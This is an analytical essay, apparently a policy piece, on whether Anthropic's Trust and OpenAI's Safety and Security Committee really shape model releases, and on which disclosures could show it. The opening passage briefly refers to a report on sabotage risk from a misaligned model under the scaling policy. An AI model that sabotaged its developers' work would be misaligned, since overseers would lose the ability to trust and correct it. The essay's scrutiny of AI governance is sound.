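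Anthropic says that the situation it feared, a careful developer pausing while careless ones continued, had not yet arisen. But its old policy was close to becoming more demanding. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. If they had, the policy would have required Anthropic to set out the risks from a misaligned model and show how it had reduced them. Anthropic concluded that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but it published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Critics can reasonably suspect that Anthropic began to doubt its promise as the promise became harder to keep.

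Version 3.0 does have one feature that looks like something a trustee would have asked for. It lets Anthropic go ahead because its rivals are doing so, but an approval requirement gives the Trust a say in exactly those cases. The trustees may have demanded this requirement in return for accepting the rewrite, or managers may equally have offered it so that the public would trust them with the new freedom. An early draft without the requirement, together with a trustee's objection to that draft, would indicate that the trustees demanded it.

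### Can a strong trustee accept a weaker rule?

The Trust's duty is to Anthropic's mission, and the mission does not require the strictest possible policy. A trustee might sincerely conclude that if Anthropic paused alone, careless companies would take the lead and humanity would be worse off. She might also think a modest promise that Anthropic will keep is better than an ambitious one that it will abandon under pressure. If she had the votes to stop the rewrite but let it pass for these reasons, she was exercising judgement rather than showing weakness.

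The same applies to OpenAI's directors. The clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards may do little harm, because the company would have to stay safer than a reckless rival and announce that it was using the clause. OpenAI also defended Astra's release by citing the strength of Astra's safeguards.

Critics can reply that every developer could make the collective action argument. If each continues because the others do, nobody stops, and each can truthfully say that its own contribution to the danger was small. The argument also supports doing what investors want, so trustees should be especially suspicious of it.

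The loosening is therefore slight evidence that the Trust is not strong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong trust would have let the rewrite through 60% of the time, because it would often have agreed with it, and a weak one 95% of the time. An observer who initially saw a 50% chance that the Trust is strong would lower that to about 39% after learning that the rewrite went through. The drop should be smaller for someone who finds Anthropic's reasoning convincing, because even a strong trust would then probably have agreed. It should be much larger for someone who thinks no independent person could accept that reasoning.

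Tightened rules would be no easier to interpret than loosened ones. If Anthropic restored its old promise, the trustees might have insisted on it, or management might have decided that its rivals had become more careful. A revision in either direction could reveal the nonprofit's or the Trust's influence only if management had resisted it, and neither company's version history records any resistance.

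## Which disclosures could reveal influence that is now confidential?

Minutes, draft launch plans and emails inside the two companies could probably settle most of what outsiders argue about, but the companies have real reasons to keep them private. Directors will voice concerns that a model is dangerous less often if they expect their remarks, which may be mistaken, to be made public. A safety committee's questions about a model's weak points would help anyone who wanted to exploit those weaknesses. A company that shows outsiders its lawyers' advice can lose the right to withhold it in court, and disclosing launch dates could help rivals.

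Because this influence is confidential, outsiders have to trust safeguards without knowing whether anyone has ever used them. Secrecy also hurts diligent overseers, since a committee that stopped a dangerous launch would get no public credit for it.

Most of these reasons weaken with time. A launch date is useless to a rival after the launch, and engineers can usually describe a software flaw safely once they have fixed it. Candour needs longer protection, but the US Federal Reserve still discloses its deliberations after a delay. It publishes the votes of its rate-setting committee at once, the minutes three weeks later and full transcripts after about five years. Ben Bernanke, now one of Anthropic's trustees, chaired that committee under those rules for eight years. Committee members still dissent, although the transcripts may make them choose their words more carefully.

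### What lawsuits can bring out

In an American civil case, each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath about anything relevant to the claims. Evidence used at trial usually becomes public. Kolter's account of the delays his committee requested comes from two pages of the *Musk v. Altman* transcript, which Not For Private Gain cites.

Lawsuits leave out information that neither side needs, which in Musk's case included most of the SSC's work. Legal advice normally stays private, and judges often seal commercial secrets. Musk's planned appeal is unlikely to reveal much more, because appeal courts work from the trial record.

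Delaware also lets stockholders inspect the minutes of board and committee meetings if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating credible signs of wrongdoing. Anyone can now buy Anthropic stock and could, in principle, use this right to inspect the minutes of its safety and risk committee. But companies usually make the stockholder promise confidentiality first, and the Trust's own minutes are not company records.

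The SSC's minutes are harder to obtain because the committee belongs to the Foundation, which has no stockholders. This arrangement, which protects the committee from investors, also means that an investor in OpenAI Group could ask for that company's minutes but not the committee's.

### What the attorneys general learn

OpenAI owes more information to state officials than to the public. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires senior people from the company to be available to meet with his office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee to be available twice a year. OpenAI must also provide timely information about its operations and its progress toward the mission, give the office the contract that grants the SSC its approval right, and notify the office before any material change to the SSC's authority.

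The Foundation must give 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change in the company's mission or a material cut in its rights over the company. The office can hire experts to review such a transaction at the Foundation's expense.

None of this obliges OpenAI to report the SSC's objections to a release, although an official could ask about them. The memorandum provides for regular meetings with the Mission & Strategy Committee but not with the SSC. Kolter has better access than the officials do. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists his right to attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and to receive whatever safety information its directors receive.

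The public learns almost nothing through this channel. Not For Private Gain found no public information on how often the meetings happen or what they cover, and California's public records law exempts records of the attorney general's investigations. A dispute over the memorandum would go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, where some documents might become public. Bonta's office could also reveal influence without publishing any documents, by stating that it had compared the SSC's records with the release dates and found that the committee had changed some of the dates. Anthropic has announced no comparable agreement with any state.

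### Reports on the public benefit

Delaware law requires a public benefit corporation (PBC) to give its stockholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. The PBC must publish that statement only if its charter or bylaws require it. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders?* overstates this duty by describing a PBC as owing a yearly report to its shareholders and the public. OpenAI must report publicly every year under its agreements with the attorneys general, and Anthropic has voluntarily promised an annual report.

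A public benefit corporation's board decides what to report. Delaware law requires the company to report on its objectives and how well it has met them, but it can comply without mentioning any disputed decision.

Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) has five main parts, on goals such as solving the technical problems of AI safety, and ends with two pages of commentary by the trustees. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei writes of the company's progress that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". The trustees' commentary would be a good place to publish a count of their objections.

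### What California's SB 53 adds

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and send it summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. A company that breaks its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

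The framework has to describe the company's internal governance, so outsiders can learn who is supposed to review a model. The law does not require the company to say whether a reviewer objected. Incident reports and the summaries on internal use are exempt from public records requests.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that it has broken the Act. Large developers must offer them an anonymous internal channel and brief officers and directors on its use at least quarterly. From 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised totals of such reports each year.

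These rules fit the SSC and the Trust badly. The Act does not protect trustees and outside directors, because they are not employees, and it does not protect staff who go to the press. An employee who knows that management disregarded the trustees would be protected only if they could also connect this to a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act. If Anthropic released a model without the Trust's approval of a risk report that needed it, the release would break the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. But the release might not break the law, because Anthropic handles its legal duties in separate documents.

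A voluntary arrangement may reveal more about what directors could have known. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The pilot does not assess the SSC's conduct, but if an assessor published a warning dated three weeks before a launch, outsiders could reasonably ask what the committee did with it.

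### When a director of a listed company resigns

Since Anthropic's shares began trading, a director's resignation in protest has been very hard to hide. US securities rules require a listed company to file a Form 8-K (Item 5.02) when a director resigns, or refuses to stand again, because of a disagreement, known to an executive officer, about the company's operations, policies or practices. The company has four business days to describe the disagreement publicly. It must attach any letter the director wrote about it, and file the director's reply if she disputes the company's account.

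If a director leaves for any other reason, the company has to disclose only the departure and its date. The rule therefore depends on the director telling somebody in charge why she is leaving. The company doesn't have to disclose anything if a director loses an argument over a release but stays on the board. Jay Kreps's resignation in May 2026 came six months too early for the rule to apply.

Item 5.02 covers directors and certain senior officers, not Anthropic's trustees. All four trustees could resign in protest at a launch, and the rule would not require Anthropic to disclose it. Anthropic might still disclose the resignations if it decided that investors needed to know, and the trustees could speak publicly unless they had promised not to.

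OpenAI has the same gap. Its shares are not listed, though its finance chief told employees in August that the company would go public in 2027 or sooner. Item 5.02 would then cover the directors of OpenAI Group, but not Kolter and Christiano, who sit only on the Foundation's board. They are the two SSC members most separate from the company, and they could resign over a model without the company having to explain why. OpenAI could fix this by promising to report Foundation directors' resignations on the same terms, and Anthropic could do the same for its trustees.

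Form 8-K should at least show who chose a new director. When a director joins without a vote at a stockholders' meeting, the company must describe any arrangement under which the director was chosen. Outsiders had to work out by elimination that the Trust had probably picked Chris Liddell, but they should not have to do that for whoever fills Kreps's seat.

### Which governing documents are public

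Anthropic filed its registration statement, with 33 exhibits, on October 26, 2026. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the trust agreement and the founders' agreement among them. Until the filing, critics could fairly complain that nobody outside Anthropic could read the rules of its Trust. On October 7, loops had asked the company to publish the trust agreement and guessed that the sale of shares might lead to its disclosure. On October 22, Bilanz still described the terms as undisclosed.

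| Document | What it can settle | Public in early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust agreement | The trustees' terms, and who can change or dissolve the Trust | Yes, since October 26 |
| The Voting Agreement mentioned in Anthropic's September charter | Whether the Trust promised to fill its seats in a certain way | No exhibit of that name on Rijo's list |
| OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation | The Foundation's rights over the company's board | Yes |
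| Contract giving the SSC its approval right | Which actions need the committee's approval | No, but OpenAI must give it to California's attorney general |
| Foundation board's written consent of September 15, 2024 | What the SSC may do without the full board | No, apart from a phrase quoted in the memorandum |
| Support and Services Agreement | What staff and resources the Foundation can demand | No |

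The missing Voting Agreement may matter less than it did, because private companies' voting agreements usually end when they go public. Rijo's list does include a stockholders' agreement. It also shows that large parts of Anthropic's commercial contracts are blacked out. Disclosure rules let companies withhold contract terms that they treat as confidential and that are not material to investors.

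Publishing a trust agreement does little harm, and Anthropic was not the first to do it. The Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's decisions about what users may post, has its trust agreement on its website. But readers can learn from Anthropic's agreement only how someone could remove a trustee, not whether a trustee has ever disagreed with Dario Amodei.

Releasing OpenAI's two unpublished SSC documents would answer narrower but useful questions. The written consent should show whether the committee needed the full board's agreement to delay a launch in 2024, which matters if Kolter's two requests came before the restructuring.

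The contract matters because the memorandum calls for "an effective approval right", which could be stronger than a power to halt. A committee with a power to halt has to notice a problem and act. Under an approval right, the company cannot release a model until the committee approves it, so inaction delays the launch, and every release should leave a dated approval in the files. The contract's wording would show which power the SSC has. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has never said publicly whether the contract is in place.

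### What critics asked OpenAI to publish

OpenAI's certificate became useful to outsiders as soon as it was on file. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) drew on the company's filings and the states' terms to conclude that the deal was much better than OpenAI's original plan. In September 2026 the coalition asked for more. It listed eight topics for OpenAI's first annual mission report, and five of them concern how the Foundation's oversight works in practice:

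- What counts as a "safety and security" decision. The SSC's approval right and the directors' duty to consider only the mission both depend on this phrase, and the coalition wants to see the contract's wording.
- When and how the SSC has required safeguards or delayed a model, whether it had a part in the decisions that led to the Hugging Face attack, and whether it reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. The coalition also wants the written consent.
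- How much money, staff and access to OpenAI's technology the committee gets, in figures that outsiders can follow from year to year.
- How the company told the committee about earlier security incidents, and what the committee did.
- How directors who sit on both boards have handled actual conflicts, and whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers.

The other three topics are how OpenAI decides which directors are independent, whether the Foundation's and the SSC's rights would survive a sale of shares, and whether OpenAI still stands by its charter's promise to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first.

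OpenAI could meet several of these requests by publishing documents it already has. The resource figures would be especially revealing because, under the memorandum, the Foundation's board makes the final decision if it disagrees with the company about what support it reasonably needs. If the SSC has no staff, its directors could therefore have insisted on some.

The request about how OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has used its authority would produce the best evidence of influence, but it doesn't cover what management wanted before the committee acted. OpenAI could truthfully report that the committee had required a safeguard even if the company's engineers were already building it.

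### A yearly report with four numbers

The SSC and the Trust could fill that gap with a much shorter report, each publishing four numbers every June for the previous calendar year. The most recent decisions covered would be about six months old by then, and few launch plans stay sensitive for that long.

"Decisions reviewed" would count the model releases and changes to the safety framework that the body examined before they became final. "Objections raised" would count written requests, from the body or any one member, to delay, restrict or refuse something. An objection would count as a "decision changed" if the outcome differed from management's dated plan in the way the objector had asked, and as an "objection overruled" if the company went ahead regardless. The remaining objections would be those the objector withdrew, perhaps because management had a good answer.

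Here are invented results for four bodies that each reviewed 20 decisions:

| | Active | Passive | Ignored | Feared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions reviewed | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Objections raised | 7 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Decisions changed | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Objections overruled | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Objections withdrawn | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The active body usually gets its way, while the ignored one works just as hard and achieves nothing. The two could look identical to outsiders who don't have the report. The feared body gets its way only because the company anticipates its objections and complies in advance, so its numbers are exactly the same as the passive body's.

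Counts of how many decisions a body reviewed and changed would be strong evidence about ordinary interventions. Suppose an active body changes 20% of the decisions it reviews, a passive one changes 2%, and an observer initially thinks each type is equally likely. If a year's report on 20 decisions shows no changes, the chance that the body is active falls from 50% to about 2%, because an active body would make no changes only about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰), compared with about 67% for a passive one (0.98²⁰). With one change, the chance would be 17%; with two, 72%; and with four, more than 99%. One such report on Anthropic's Trust would probably be much more informative than the three years without a public veto have been.

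The shift in belief should be smaller because decisions made by the same people in the same year are not independent, and even an active body might go a year without management proposing anything objectionable. The inference also depends on the counts being reported honestly.

### How to game the report, and how to make that harder

Managers could submit a reckless plan so that the committee would soften it into the one they already wanted. The report would then show a changed decision even though the managers' intended plan had not changed. Measuring changes against the plan that management had already given its engineers and sales staff would help, because giving them a fake plan would disrupt their work.

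Trivial changes could also inflate the count. A sensible rule would include only changes that move a release by at least a week, add or remove a safeguard, or alter who gets access to the model. Managers could keep awkward releases out of the count by calling them updates. If the report listed every model reviewed, without marking which ones drew objections, outsiders could compare the list with the company's releases.

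Members of the SSC or the Trust might themselves distort the counts, by filing objections they don't care about to look busy or by raising serious ones by phone to spare a manager embarrassment. Management would dislike the "overruled" figure most, so it might press members to withdraw objections before a vote. Many withdrawals and few changes would therefore be a warning sign, though they could also mean management answers objections well.

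An outside reviewer could check the numbers by picking three of the 20 decisions at random each year and reading everything about them, from the first draft onward. If the company falsified one entry a year, the reviewer would have a 15% chance of picking it in any one year and about a 56% chance of picking at least one over five years. The reviewer might also find an abandoned plan and a message saying the trustees would never accept it. That would be evidence of anticipatory compliance, which the four numbers don't measure.

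Bonta's office would be a natural reviewer for OpenAI, but the memorandum requires the Foundation to pay for experts only on transactions that need 21 days' notice, so the two sides would have to broaden it. Anthropic's trustees can already approve the outside reviewers of the company's risk reports, and could ask to approve the reviewer here too. Anthropic would also have more reason than OpenAI, for now, to be careful, because investors in a listed company can sue over materially false statements that affected its share price.
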